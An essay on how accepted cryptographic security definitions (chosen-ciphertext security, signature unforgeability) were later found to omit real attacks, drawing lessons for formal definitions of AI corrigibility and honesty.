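# What broken security definitions suggest about formal specifications of AI alignment

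## What a security definition is and how one can fail

In cryptography, a security definition states exactly what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. Provable security is the practice of writing such a definition and then proving that any successful attack would also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. Thousands of papers now use this approach. In several cases, though, an accepted definition turned out years later to omit a harm, or an ability of attackers, that mattered in practice. AI safety researchers have more recently begun to write formal definitions of properties such as an AI system's honesty or its readiness to be shut down. Because these definitions have a short history, the longer history of cryptography is a reasonable place to look for ways they might fail.

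### From "nobody has broken it" to a proof

Until the early 1980s the only evidence that an encryption scheme was good was that clever people had tried to break it and failed. The cryptographer Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, describes the routine: recognise a problem, devise a scheme, wait for attacks, revise the scheme when they come. Two graduate students at Berkeley proposed something better. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, first asked what encryption should achieve, then built a scheme and proved that it achieved it, given an assumption about a hard problem in number theory. (The history is messier than that. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, gives their paper the pivotal role but lists several others from the same years that contributed.)

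In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret can decrypt it. The schemes of the day relied on functions that are easy to compute and hard to undo without the secret. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that such a function might still be easy to undo for special inputs, such as English sentences, and might reveal part of a message even while hiding the whole. They compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief. An onlooker will still recognise his mother, sister or close friends, and can see the height and hair colour of people he cannot identify.

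Goldwasser and Micali's remedy was to make encryption random, so that one message has many possible encrypted forms (ciphertexts). *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), the journal version of their paper, sets the goal that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext could also have been computed without it. They then proved that a scheme meets this goal if it meets another condition, which is easier to work with and takes the form of a game.

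### The two-message game

The players are an attacker and a challenger, who stands in for the honest users. Albrecht, in *Definitions!*, a set of lecture slides, gives a modern version for encryption with a shared secret key. It runs like this:

1. The challenger picks a secret key at random and tosses a fair coin. The result, b, is 0 or 1, and the challenger keeps it hidden.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and submits both.
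3. The challenger encrypts m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1, and hands back the ciphertext.
4. The attacker may submit further pairs. The key and the coin stay as they were.
5. The attacker announces a guess, b′, and wins if b′ = b.

Anyone can win half the time by guessing, so the measure of an attacker A is how far A departs from one half:

Adv(A) = | Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2 |

An attacker who guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one who is always right has advantage 1/2. We take the absolute value because an attacker who is always wrong could always be right by reversing its answer. Some papers double the scale. *An Obsession with Definitions* (Rogaway, 2019) uses 2·Pr[b′ = b] − 1, which gives a perfect attacker an advantage of 1.

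An attacker can easily win this game if the scheme always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The attacker first submits m₀ as both messages in a pair to get its ciphertext, then submits m₀ and m₁ and checks whether the new ciphertext matches the first.

No practical scheme can keep every attacker's advantage at exactly zero, because an attacker could guess the key or, with unlimited time, try all the keys. Definitions therefore require the advantage to be tiny for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing effort. In Albrecht's example, a related game about random-looking bits, the attacker gets 2⁶⁴ steps and its advantage must be below 2⁻⁶⁴.

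The encryption service in step 3 is an oracle, a service in a game that answers the attacker's queries. What a definition guarantees depends largely on which oracles it provides. In Goldwasser and Micali's definition, the attacker only eavesdrops. A later, more demanding definition also lets the attacker request decryptions of ciphertexts it chooses, and a scheme can be secure against the eavesdropper but not against this stronger attacker.

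### What a reduction shows

The proof in provable security is nearly always a reduction, which is a method for turning any successful attack into a solution of the hard problem. Goldwasser and Micali illustrate this with a result of Michael Rabin's. Rabin's scheme encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who owned a magic box that could undo this for 1% of the squares could use it to find the primes. The owner picks a random number i, squares it, and gives the box the result. Every such square has four square roots, and the box's answer can't depend on which one the owner started from, so on average half of its correct answers will be a root other than i or −i. Such a root reveals a factor of N, because the difference between it and i is divisible by one of the secret primes. (With N = 77, both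 4 and 18 have the square 16, and their difference, 14, shares the factor 7 with 77.) Each attempt works with probability 0.5%, so about 200 attempts should be enough.

So no such box exists if factoring large numbers is hard, which the theorem doesn't prove. The theorem also covers only boxes that break the scheme on numbers in general, and Goldwasser and Micali saw that this left a gap, because users care about their messages. Real messages, such as English sentences, make up a vanishingly small share of the numbers below N. Suppose a box can decrypt only real messages. If its owner squares a real message, the box returns that same message, which doesn't help with factoring. If the owner squares a random number, none of the square's roots is likely to be a real message, so the box returns nothing. An eavesdropper with this box could read everybody's mail without being able to factor N,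 and Rabin's theorem would still be true.

### Four places for a failure

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have published critiques of provable security since 2004. In an overview of that work, Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide the enterprise into four parts, and each has failed at some time:

1. Protocol description, which sets out every step of the system. Lindell's 2009 security proof for Bluetooth pairing treated the devices as checking the whole of each point they exchange on a curve, whereas real devices checked only one of its two coordinates, and in 2018 Biham and Neumann broke the pairing by tampering with the other.
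2. Definition, which sets out the attacker's abilities and goal. The standard definition for digital signatures, from 1984, does not rule out that Bob could make a key of his own under which Alice's signature passes as Bob's.
3. Assumption, which names the problem believed to be hard. One encryption scheme relied on the difficulty of a new family of quadratic equations, and other researchers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one proposed setting and 30 minutes for another.
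4. Proof, which ties the other three together. The 1994 proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for public-key encryption, had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years.

Ideally, they add, there is a further stage, in which the cryptographer tells practitioners exactly what the theorem guarantees and no more.

The cryptographic cases in the following sections are failures of definition or of description. In a failure of description, the model (the simplified system that the theorem is about) differs from the system people use. A correct proof prevents neither kind of failure. A careful reader can find a mistake in a proof by checking it, and can challenge an assumption because it is stated in the theorem. But a harm that the definition omits may appear nowhere in the paper, so readers have to think of it themselves. The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart. Koblitz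 and Menezes list a 2001 proof about encrypted web traffic under inadequate definitions, but its model left out padding, the filler added to messages before encryption, so the failure could equally be called one of description.

Albrecht's slides show how a security definition can fail by trying several definitions of a secure cipher. One requires that an attacker who sees the ciphertext not learn the key. A "cipher" that outputs the message unchanged meets this requirement, because it never uses the key. Another requires that the attacker not learn the message, but a cipher that scrambles the first half and leaves the second half readable meets that too. Requiring that the attacker learn nothing about the message is too strict, since the ciphertext reveals at least the message's length. A definition can allow for the length and require that the attacker learn nothing else from a ciphertext,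 but comparing two ciphertexts may still reveal information. If Alice gives the same enthusiastic yes when asked whether she likes pizza and whether she wants to commit crimes, a deterministic cipher produces the same ciphertext both times, and an eavesdropper who heard the questions knows that she gave the same answer to both.

The two-message game catches the repeated yes, but it lets the attacker submit only messages of equal length, because length is the one thing the scheme is not meant to hide. Rogaway describes this as a common motif: a definition allows the leak that nobody can avoid and requires that nothing significant leak beyond it. Allowing that leak can cause problems later. Albrecht gives an example in which a programmer compresses each message before passing it to a scheme that satisfies the game. Two messages of equal length can compress to different lengths, so the length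 of the ciphertext now depends on the content of the message. The encryption scheme still meets its definition, but the larger system leaks information about that content. Cryptographers use the word "composition" for putting a component inside a larger system, and a guarantee proved for the component alone may not hold there.

### Dates, and what "accepted" means

Each case has up to three dates. The first is when the definition, or the proof that relied on it, was published. The second is when someone first publicly showed that the definition was inadequate, and the time to discovery is the number of years between these two dates. The third is when the first practical attack appeared, if there has been one, which may be at the same time as the demonstration or long after it. For Bluetooth pairing, the proof was published in 2009 and the demonstration and practical attack both appeared in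 2018, so the time to discovery is nine years.

How long a scheme or definition survived depends on when you start counting. OCB2, a scheme that encrypts messages and protects them from tampering, was published in 2004, became an international standard in 2009 and was broken by practical attacks in 2018, 14 years after publication but only nine after standardisation. The fault was in the proof, so the example is useful here only for its dates. Papers can also have more than one date. Goldwasser and Micali presented their definition at a conference in 1982 and published the journal version in 1984, while *Proofs Probable*, a profile of the two in Communications of the ACM, dates the paper to 1983. It makes sense to count from the earliest public version, because critics could start examining it then.

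Acceptance is harder to date, because it comes in degrees. A definition may be used only for a proof in the paper that introduces it. Other researchers may take it up, a standards body may adopt a scheme proved secure under it, and companies may then ship products that use the scheme. These steps can be years apart, but a definition can also spread quickly. Rogaway gives the example of a 2012 definition for encrypting a message piece by piece as it arrives. By 2014, a dozen entries in an international competition for encryption schemes were claimed to satisfy it. Rogaway and colleagues published a critique in 2015, and Rogaway later said the definition "doesn't make a whole lot of sense", in part because it did not give the privacy its users expected.

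It may be unclear which definition the field has accepted. The standard game with a decryption oracle has to forbid the attacker from asking the oracle to decrypt the challenge ciphertext. In *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA*, Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2009) found several ways of writing that prohibition and showed that, for public-key encryption, the resulting definitions are not all equivalent, so researchers who thought they were using the same established definition could have been using different ones.

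### What definitions are for

Rogaway, who has spent much of a career writing definitions, thinks a definition can be worth writing even if it turns out to be flawed. The 2004 essay argues that a definition's purpose is to capture an idea, such as privacy, precisely enough that people can think and talk about it, which is worthwhile even when no theorem follows. Definitions also help attackers. When the US National Security Agency released a scheme for combined encryption and authentication, Rogaway and another team each broke it right away. Rogaway took less than a day, and credits this to knowing the definition such a scheme has to meet.

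Rogaway expects first attempts at a definition to contain errors. His examples include a definition for distributing secret keys that he and Mihir Bellare published in 1995, which required the attacker's test of a key to be the last move in the game. Charles Rackoff soon showed by example that this restriction allowed a protocol to satisfy the definition and still be unsafe in some applications. The definition was fixed by dropping the restriction. Rogaway thinks such errors do not greatly reduce the value of a good definition, and that people will eventually find and fix them if the definition is important.

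The 2012 essay goes further and argues that people invent definitions, influenced by their field's habits, rather than discover them, so a definition should be judged afterwards by how much interesting work it has led to. This seems right as a measure of how fruitful a definition is. But it is a poor measure of whether the definition covers what its users need, as the 2012 definition with its dozen adopters shows, and someone deciding whether to rely on a proof needs to know whether it does.

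Rogaway also guessed in 2004, while admitting he had no particular evidence, that definitions could do for other parts of computer science what they had done for cryptography. Researchers have tried to write such definitions for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, without resisting or manipulating them. Honesty is reporting what one believes, while truthfulness is saying what is true, so a system that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest but not truthful. Deception is intentionally causing another to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself, and a carefully chosen true statement can do it. People want formal versions of these concepts for much the same reasons that cryptographers wanted a definition of privacy. Tests cover only the situations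 somebody thought to try, whereas a theorem would cover every situation in its model. But to prove that a system is corrigible, someone must first define resistance and manipulation.

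## Encryption against an attacker who can get messages decrypted

Rabin's squaring scheme was the first public-key scheme to come with a reduction. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, presented this as an advantage over RSA (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1978), which someone might break without factoring. Ron Rivest soon noticed that Rabin's proof also gives a method for breaking Rabin's scheme if the attacker can get the key's owner to decrypt a few chosen numbers. Williams (1980) published the observation in *A modification of the RSA public-key encryption procedure*.

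### A proof that doubles as an attack

The factoring procedure in the proof works just as well without a magic box if the attacker can get Alice, who holds the secret key, to find the square roots. With N = 77 again, the attacker squares 4 and asks Alice to decrypt 16. Her answer will be 4, 73, 18 or 59, since all four have the square 16 and she can't tell which one the attacker started from. If she answers 18 or 59, the attacker subtracts 4 and gets either 14, which shares the factor 7 with 77, or 55, which shares the factor 11. If she answers 4 or 73, the attacker has learned nothing and tries another number. Each attempt works half the time, so ten decryptions give the attacker more than a 99.9% chance of factoring N.

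Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, compare this with what happens to basic RSA, where an attacker who gets one chosen decryption can read one message. With Rabin's scheme, the attacker gets the secret key and can read everything Alice receives from then on. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it concerns an attacker who has only the public key and some ciphertexts.

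Rabin had seen part of the problem. The 1979 paper is mostly about digital signatures, and signing a message in Rabin's scheme means finding a square root, so an adversary could submit messages for signature in the hope of factoring N. Rabin didn't think this was a serious threat, because the signer first scrambles the message with a public compressing function, but he still had the signer attach a random suffix of, say, 60 bits so that the adversary couldn't choose the number whose root was returned. The time to discovery is therefore zero for signatures and less than two years for encryption (January 1979 to November 1980).

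Rabin's proof doesn't cover the scheme once the random suffix is added. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest pointed out in *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem* (1984) that someone who can forge signatures with random suffixes can no longer use this ability to extract the root of a number of their choice. They also described a more general problem, which they credited to Williams. Suppose a proof gives a method for factoring N with the help of a forgery subroutine. An attacker can follow the method and ask the real user for a signature whenever it calls for the subroutine. It seems to follow that any scheme with such a proof must be breakable once an attacker can choose what the user signs, and cryptographers believed this for several years.

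Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this problem by having each user publish a random value along with the key and making every signature depend on that value. The factoring method in their proof needs forgeries for random values that it chooses itself, but the real user signs only with the published one. An attacker who tries to use the real user as the subroutine therefore gets signatures for the wrong random value, which don't help with factoring.

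### A sealed bid that a rival can double

Semantic security is Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 goal that a ciphertext should not help an eavesdropper compute anything about the message. Their two-message game includes no decryption oracle, so semantic security gives no guarantee against Rivest's kind of attacker, even though Williams's paper was already two years old. It also doesn't address the possibility that someone could change an encrypted message without reading it.

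For example, bidders in a sealed-bid auction might use ElGamal encryption, a scheme built on powers of a fixed number. In this toy version, that number is 2, and everyone keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

1. The auctioneer picks a secret exponent, 3, and publishes 2³ = 8.
2. Alice wants to bid 6. She picks a random exponent, 5, and computes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. She also computes 8⁵, which leaves 16, and uses this as a mask: 16 × 6 = 96, which leaves 4. She sends the pair (9, 4).
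3. The auctioneer raises 9 to the secret exponent. The result is 729, which leaves 16, so the auctioneer now has Alice's mask. The only bid that gives 4 when multiplied by 16 is 6.

A rival who intercepts (9, 4) can double the second number and submit (9, 8). The auctioneer recovers the same mask, 16, and decrypts the bid as 12, because 16 × 12 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 8. The rival has bid twice what Alice bid without knowing either amount.

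Numbers this small provide no secrecy. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) explains that ElGamal encryption with a suitable large prime in place of 23 is semantically secure if it is hard to tell, given 2ˣ and 2ʸ, whether a third number is 2ˣʸ. The doubling trick works with a prime of any size. Shoup's own bidding example uses basic RSA and a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. If Alice bids in multiples of ten, a competitor can undercut her by exactly 10% without learning her price.

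Cryptographers call a scheme malleable if an attacker can alter messages in this way. An attacker who gets the altered message decrypted can then work out the original. When the auctioneer opens the rival's bid and announces 12, the rival halves it and learns that Alice bid 6, even though the auctioneer revealed only the contents of the rival's ciphertext.

### Adding a decryption oracle

Between 1990 and 1991 three papers strengthened the definition. Moni Naor and Moti Yung (1990) gave the attacker a decryption oracle, but only until the challenger hands over the challenge ciphertext. People call this a lunchtime attack, as if the attacker could use Alice's computer only while she was out at lunch. The definition rules out Rabin's basic scheme, since an attacker could use the oracle to extract the secret key and then decrypt later messages. It still doesn't cover the auction rival, who needs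 to query the oracle about a ciphertext made from Alice's, when the oracle is no longer available.

Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon (1991) let the attacker keep using the oracle after seeing the challenge, on any ciphertext except the challenge itself. ElGamal is not secure against this attacker, who can double the second number of the challenge, ask for the decryption of the result, and halve the answer to learn which of the two messages the challenger encrypted.

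In *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, Dolev, Dwork and Naor changed the attacker's goal. Their definition requires that an attacker who sees a ciphertext cannot produce a different one whose message is meaningfully related to the original, such as a number one greater or twice as large. The 1991 conference version mentions contract bidding as an application. They also built the first encryption scheme with a proof of security against a strong chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker picks ciphertexts and learns how they decrypt. The scheme was impractical. Shoup estimates that encrypting one short message would have produced gigabytes of ciphertext and taken trillions of operations on long numbers. Ronald Cramer and Shoup published the first practical scheme with such a proof in 1998. It takes about twice as much computation as ElGamal. It attaches a check value to each ciphertext, and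 the receiver refuses to decrypt unless the check value is right.

By 1998 there were two goals, secrecy and non-malleability, and three levels of access for the attacker: no oracle, the lunchtime oracle, and the oracle that stays available. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) shows which of the six combinations imply which others. With no oracle or a lunchtime oracle, a scheme can keep messages secret and still be malleable. If the oracle stays available, the two goals are equivalent, and a scheme that meets Rackoff and Simon's definition meets all six. This is a good reason to regard their definition as the right one, because people with different concerns arrived at equivalent definitions.

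If a scheme satisfies both the lunchtime definition and Rackoff and Simon's, adding a bit that the receiver ignores to the end of every ciphertext makes it fail Rackoff and Simon's but not the lunchtime one. The extra bit doesn't help the lunchtime attacker, but an attacker with continuing access can flip it in the challenge, submit the result as a different ciphertext and get the message back. In the auction, a rival could flip the bit in Alice's encrypted bid and submit it as their own, even if the auctioneer rejected exact duplicates. No definition of encryption prevents exact duplicates, since anyone can copy a string of bits. Shoup leaves that problem to the designers of the larger system.

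The weaknesses of semantic security surfaced at different times. Rivest's attack was in print before the definition existed, but the first definition to account for such attackers came eight years after semantic security. Malleability took nine years to surface, from 1982 to 1991. The lunchtime definition lasted one year before Rackoff and Simon published a stronger one. In each case, other theorists exposed the gap by writing the next definition.

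Rackoff and Simon's rule can look contrived, and Bellare and colleagues themselves ask why an attacker with a decryption oracle would be unable to use it on the one ciphertext that matters. They reply that something very like this happens when two computers use encryption to agree on a key, and that nobody should read the game too literally. It describes what a scheme needs for designers to build other systems on it safely. Koblitz and Menezes add that Alice might well decrypt something for a former business partner, or for a user who claims to have lost data in a crash. More importantly, a scheme that is safe when the attacker sees whole decryptions is also safe when the attacker sees only part of one.

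### A million questions to a web server

Partial decryptions turned out to be easy to get. In the 1990s, web browsers and servers set up secure connections with the SSL protocol. The browser chose a secret, formatted it according to the industry standard PKCS #1, and encrypted it with RSA. A correctly formatted message consisted of two fixed bytes, random padding, a zero byte and then the secret. If a decrypted message had the wrong format, the server sent back an error and closed the connection.

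Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that the error message was enough to decrypt a recorded ciphertext. RSA is malleable in much the same way as ElGamal, so an attacker can turn an encryption of an unknown message into an encryption of a chosen multiple of it. The attacker sends many of these variants to the server, and nearly all produce errors. When one doesn't, the attacker learns that dividing this multiple of the message by the RSA modulus leaves a remainder that begins with the two fixed bytes, so the message must lie in certain ranges. Further accepted variants narrow the ranges until one value is left.

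Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about 2²⁰ queries, roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. In tests against his own simulated server, it took between 300,000 and 2 million. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers and found that one was safe and two revealed the information the attack needs. One of those two checked only the format, and the other checked more but sent different errors for different faults.

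Bleichenbacher's attack showed that SSL needed a scheme that met Rackoff and Simon's definition. Such a scheme would have stopped the attack, as Koblitz and Menezes note. Semantic security would not have been enough, because it assumes an attacker who never sends anything to the server. PKCS #1 had no security proof at the time, so the attack did not refute a theorem or break a definition that the standard had claimed to meet. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a post by the AI alignment research institute MIRI, cites both Rivest's observation and Bleichenbacher's attack as cases where a system's formal security requirements may fail to capture what an attacker can do. That description fits Rivest's observation but not Bleichenbacher's attack, because PKCS #1 had no formal security requirements.

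Before 1998 many people regarded weakness to chosen-ciphertext attacks as "only a theoretical weakness", in Bleichenbacher's words, because they assumed the attacker would need complete decryptions. Shoup says practitioners had not taken the stronger definition seriously because they thought the attacks too hard to mount and the protection too expensive. The designers of SET, a protocol for card payments, already disagreed and had chosen an encryption scheme that offered more than semantic security. After the attack, PKCS #1 moved quickly to OAEP, a padding method from 1994 whose proof later turned out to have a gap. Shoup thought the change should have come long before. The attack that persuaded industry it needed the stronger definition came seven years after Rackoff and Simon proposed it.

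Even the stronger definition assumes an oracle that reveals less than a real server can. When a ciphertext is invalid, the game's oracle reports only that fact. In 2001 James Manger attacked a version of RSA with OAEP by using the wording of error messages or the time a server took to reject a ciphertext. Koblitz and Menezes list this attack among those that conventional definitions leave out. Padding in TLS, the successor to SSL, caused similar problems.

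### Four versions of one rule

By the late 1990s most researchers treated Rackoff and Simon's definition as settled, though some questions remained open. Semantic security is the property people want, and the two-message game is a convenient substitute for it. Goldwasser and Micali had proved the two equivalent only against an eavesdropper. According to Koblitz and Menezes, every proof in the literature used the game, but until 2002 nobody considered in print whether the two are also equivalent against an attacker with a decryption oracle. Two papers then proved that they are.

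The rule that the attacker may not ask for the decryption of the challenge also left details unsettled. Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz compared versions of the rule in 2009 and found that not all of them are equivalent for public-key encryption. The rule can apply throughout the game or only after the attacker has seen the challenge. The game can count a forbidden query as a loss, or the definition can consider only attackers who never make one.

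Combining these choices can change who counts as an attacker, even though they look like matters of taste. Suppose the ban covers the whole game and the definition admits only attackers who are certain never to break it. Early in the game the challenge doesn't exist yet, so an attacker can be certain only by avoiding every ciphertext that might later become the challenge. This excludes some attackers whom a looser wording would admit, and a proof under the stricter wording doesn't cover them.

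Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found that all four versions of the definition they considered are equivalent for key encapsulation, a related tool that encrypts a freshly generated random key instead of a message somebody has chosen. The discrepancy in public-key encryption had gone unnoticed for 18 years after Rackoff and Simon's paper, in a definition the three described as "supposedly well-established and unambiguous". Specialists had again found the problem, and Bellare had co-written the 1998 comparison. The flaw is much milder than Rivest's or Bleichenbacher's because it comes from a disagreement between texts, not from a harm that everyone had overlooked. It still matters to anyone who wants to use one paper's scheme in another paper's protocol.

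Cryptographers have also had to extend the definition to cover new kinds of attacker. Alamati and Maram note in *Quantum CCA-Secure PKE, Revisited* (2025) that it does not guarantee privacy against an attacker who can send the decryption oracle quantum queries, which combine many ciphertexts in a single request. Dan Boneh and Mark Zhandry published a definition that covers such queries in 2013, 22 years after Rackoff and Simon's.

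## Digital signatures that someone else can claim

The 1984 paper in which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest resolved the paradox about signature proofs also defined what a secure signature is, and cryptographers still use their definition. (The journal version appeared in 1988.) A signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The definition is a game:

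1. The challenger makes a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends messages of its choice to a signing oracle and gets back valid signatures on them. It can choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that it never sent to the oracle.

A scheme is unforgeable if no realistic attacker has more than a tiny chance of winning. This definition is demanding because gibberish counts as a new message and the signing oracle gives the attacker the same kind of access that breaks Rabin's basic scheme.

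The security game for signatures has only one key pair, which the challenger makes honestly. *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers et al., 2019) points out that the definition puts no requirement on what happens when someone checks a signature with a dishonestly made key, so such a key can make Alice's signature pass as Bob's.

### One winning ticket, two owners

Koblitz and Menezes illustrate the problem with an online lottery. Each player signs a chosen number and sends in the signature. A winner claims the prize by presenting a certified public key, which the organiser uses to check the winning signature. Suppose Alice's number wins, but before she claims the prize, Bob makes a key pair under which the same number has the same signature. He gets his public key certified, presents it first and collects the money. This isn't forgery under the 1984 definition, because Bob never produced a new signature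 under Alice's key.

Bob can do this with RSA. An RSA public key consists of a modulus, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent. To check a signature, you raise it to the exponent, divide by the modulus and compare the remainder with the message. (Real systems sign a scrambled and padded version of the message.) Here is an example with tiny numbers:

1. Alice's modulus is 33 and her exponent is 3. Her lottery number is 5 and her signature on it is 14, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33.
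2. Bob picks the primes 3 and 17, so his modulus is 51. He looks for an exponent that turns 14 into 5 and finds 13, because 14¹³ leaves 5 when divided by 51.
3. Bob knows his own primes, so he can work out the matching secret exponent, which is 5. If he signs the number 5 himself, he gets 5⁵ = 3,125, which leaves 14. He can therefore convince a certificate authority that he holds the secret key.

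The search in step 2 is called the discrete logarithm problem, and Bob can make it easy by choosing a weak modulus.

If everyone must use the exponent 3, Bob can no longer pick a modulus first and then solve for the exponent. He needs a modulus that divides 14³ − 5 = 2,739. With numbers this small he could factor 2,739 and use 3 × 83 as his modulus, but with real keys he would have to find large factors of a number about three times as long as Alice's modulus. Koblitz and Menezes note that this benefit of fixing the exponent goes against the conventional wisdom that more randomness in the choice of keys makes a system safer.

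Simon Blake-Wilson and Alfred Menezes described the trick, now known as duplicate-signature key selection, in 1999, which makes the time to discovery 15 years. They attacked Station-to-Station, a 1992 protocol in which two parties agree on a secret key and use signatures to prove who they are. The attacker waits for Alice's last message to Bob, makes a key that also verifies her signature, gets it certified and replaces Alice's certificate with the new one. The attacker can't read anything Alice sends afterwards, but Bob thinks it comes from the attacker. If Bob is a bank and Alice sends a deposit, Bob credits the attacker's account.

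Blake-Wilson and Menezes suggested adding both parties' names to the text that each of them signs. Baek and Kim then found a way around this. The attacker makes a key under which Alice's signature is valid for a different text, which has the attacker's name in place of hers.

Koblitz and Menezes attribute the gap to how people saw digital signatures in 1984. Nobody foresaw online lotteries, auctions or cryptocurrencies, and people thought of digital signatures as improved handwritten ones. Nobody has a motive to claim someone else's handwritten signature. Andrew Ayer notes in *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015) that a handwritten signature is also supposed to identify one person, whereas a digital signature alone doesn't identify a key. The comparison with handwriting may have made it easy to assume that digital signatures had this property too.

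### The Let's Encrypt draft

Ayer was writing about a flaw he had found in ACME, the protocol that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates to websites automatically. A certificate is the authority's statement that a public key belongs to a particular site, and browsers rely on it to set up secure connections. Let's Encrypt therefore uses ACME to check that whoever asks for a certificate controls the site.

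In the mid-2015 draft, an owner could prove control of a site through DNS, the internet's directory of site names. The owner signed a response to the server's challenge and posted the signature in the site's DNS record, which only the site's administrator can edit. The server checked the signature with the owner's account key and then looked for the same signature in the record.

Ayer (2015) reported the problem to the protocol's mailing list on 11 August, in *Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04*. Suppose Alice has proved control of her site and her signature is still in its DNS record. An attacker requests a certificate for the same site and gets a new challenge. The attacker then creates a key that makes Alice's old signature valid for the attacker's answer to that challenge, and switches to it as the account key. The signature passes the server's check and matches the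 one in Alice's DNS record, so the server treats the attacker as the person who put it there.

The simplest key for this purpose has an exponent of 1, so signing with it does nothing. The RSA software behind Let's Encrypt accepted such keys. Ayer didn't consider this a bug, because strange keys do no harm when people use signatures properly.

Anyone on the internet could have used the flaw to get a valid certificate for a site whose owner had an RSA account key and had left the signature in place. An attacker who could also intercept the site's traffic could then have read and altered it. Let's Encrypt soon blocked the attack by requiring each challenge to be finished with the same account key that started it. Browsers didn't yet trust its certificates, though according to Jackson and colleagues they were six weeks away from doing so. The designers then removed the signature from the proof.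 Owners now post a random token and a hash (a short fingerprint) of their account's public key. Let's Encrypt switched off the old challenges on 19 November 2015.

Ayer calls this a misuse of signatures. The definition's guarantee held, but the protocol's designers had also assumed that a signature identifies one key and one message, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Koblitz and Menezes list the same incident under inadequate definitions. Both descriptions are accurate, but they assign responsibility differently. Calling it misuse makes every protocol designer responsible for knowing what unforgeability leaves out. By 2015 the attack had been in print for 16 years, yet the designers of a major security protocol missed it, as did specialists in checking protocols.

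### Protocols that had already passed a proof

Programs such as ProVerif and Tamarin search a description of a protocol for attacks and return either an attack or a proof that none exists within their model. Researchers have used them on the current version of TLS and on 5G. For about 20 years, their only rule for signatures was that a signature passes the check if the message and public key match the ones used to make it. Because no other rule let a signature pass, each signature in these models fit only one key and one message, although the 1984 definition doesn't guarantee either restriction.

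Jackson and colleagues corrected this in two ways. First they gave the simulated attacker four specific abilities that unforgeable schemes can allow:

- making a new key that fits an existing signature
- altering a signature without making it invalid
- re-signing a message without knowing what it is
- making a key for which one signature fits several messages

Jackson and colleagues knew that their list of four attacker abilities might be incomplete, so they also wrote a general model. In this model, an honest signature passes with an honest key, a forged one fails, and repeating a check gives the same result. The attacker decides the outcome of every other check. A proof in this model holds whatever a scheme does with dishonest keys, including things nobody has thought of yet. But a real attacker may not be able to carry out an attack found in the general model. If none of the four specific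 abilities produces the attack, Jackson and colleagues recommend treating the protocol as "Not Proven".

They applied Tamarin with the new models to protocols that earlier analyses had declared secure, and found attacks on all of these:

| Protocol | Earlier proofs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| WS-Security handshake for web services | 2006, 2008 | Pass off a client's request as its own and read the reply |
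| Station-to-Station, two versions | 2012 | Make one party believe it shares a key with the attacker |
| DRKey and OPT, for secure routing | 2014 | Send a packet by a different route from the one its sender and receiver believe it took |
| ACME draft | 2017 | Get a certificate for someone else's site |

The attacks on Station-to-Station and ACME were public before the proofs appeared. The 2017 analysis of ACME concluded that the vulnerable draft had stronger security properties than an earlier draft. But the earlier draft was safe from Ayer's attack because it didn't use a signature in the DNS record.

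The attacks on WS-Security and DRKey were new. In WS-Security's signature confirmation feature, the server's signature on a reply also covers the client's signature on the request, which is meant to tie each reply to one request. This relies on the client's signature belonging to only one client. An attacker can make a key that also verifies that signature, forward the request under their own certificate and receive a reply they can decrypt. Tamarin found this attack in five seconds. If the request contained login details, the reply might contain a cookie that gives access to the account. Several widely used software packages had used this handshake by default.

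In DRKey, each router on a path signs a secret key that it will share with the sender and receiver. A dishonest router can take an honest router's signature on such a key and re-sign the key in an accomplice's name, without knowing the key. The sender and receiver then believe their packets pass through the accomplice, who can bill them for the honest router's work. DRKey's designers agreed the problem was serious and adopted the fix that Jackson and colleagues proposed.

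### Three further properties

These attacks suggested building the missing guarantees into signature schemes, so that protocol designers wouldn't have to know about the gap. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, set out three properties, which they had first posted in 2020:

- Exclusive ownership: a signature is valid under only one public key.
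- Message-bound signatures: a signature is valid for only one message, even if the signer made the key dishonestly.
- Non-resignability: someone who sees a signature on an unknown message cannot produce a signature on that message under another key.

Earlier work had defined versions of exclusive ownership and message binding, but nobody had yet written a cryptographic definition of non-resignability.

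They also described the BUFF transform (short for "beyond unforgeability features"), which adds all three properties to any scheme. The signer hashes the public key together with the message, signs the hash and attaches the hash to the signature. To claim Alice's signature, Bob would need a key of his own that gives the same hash, and a good hash function makes finding one infeasible. The only drawback is a slightly longer signature.

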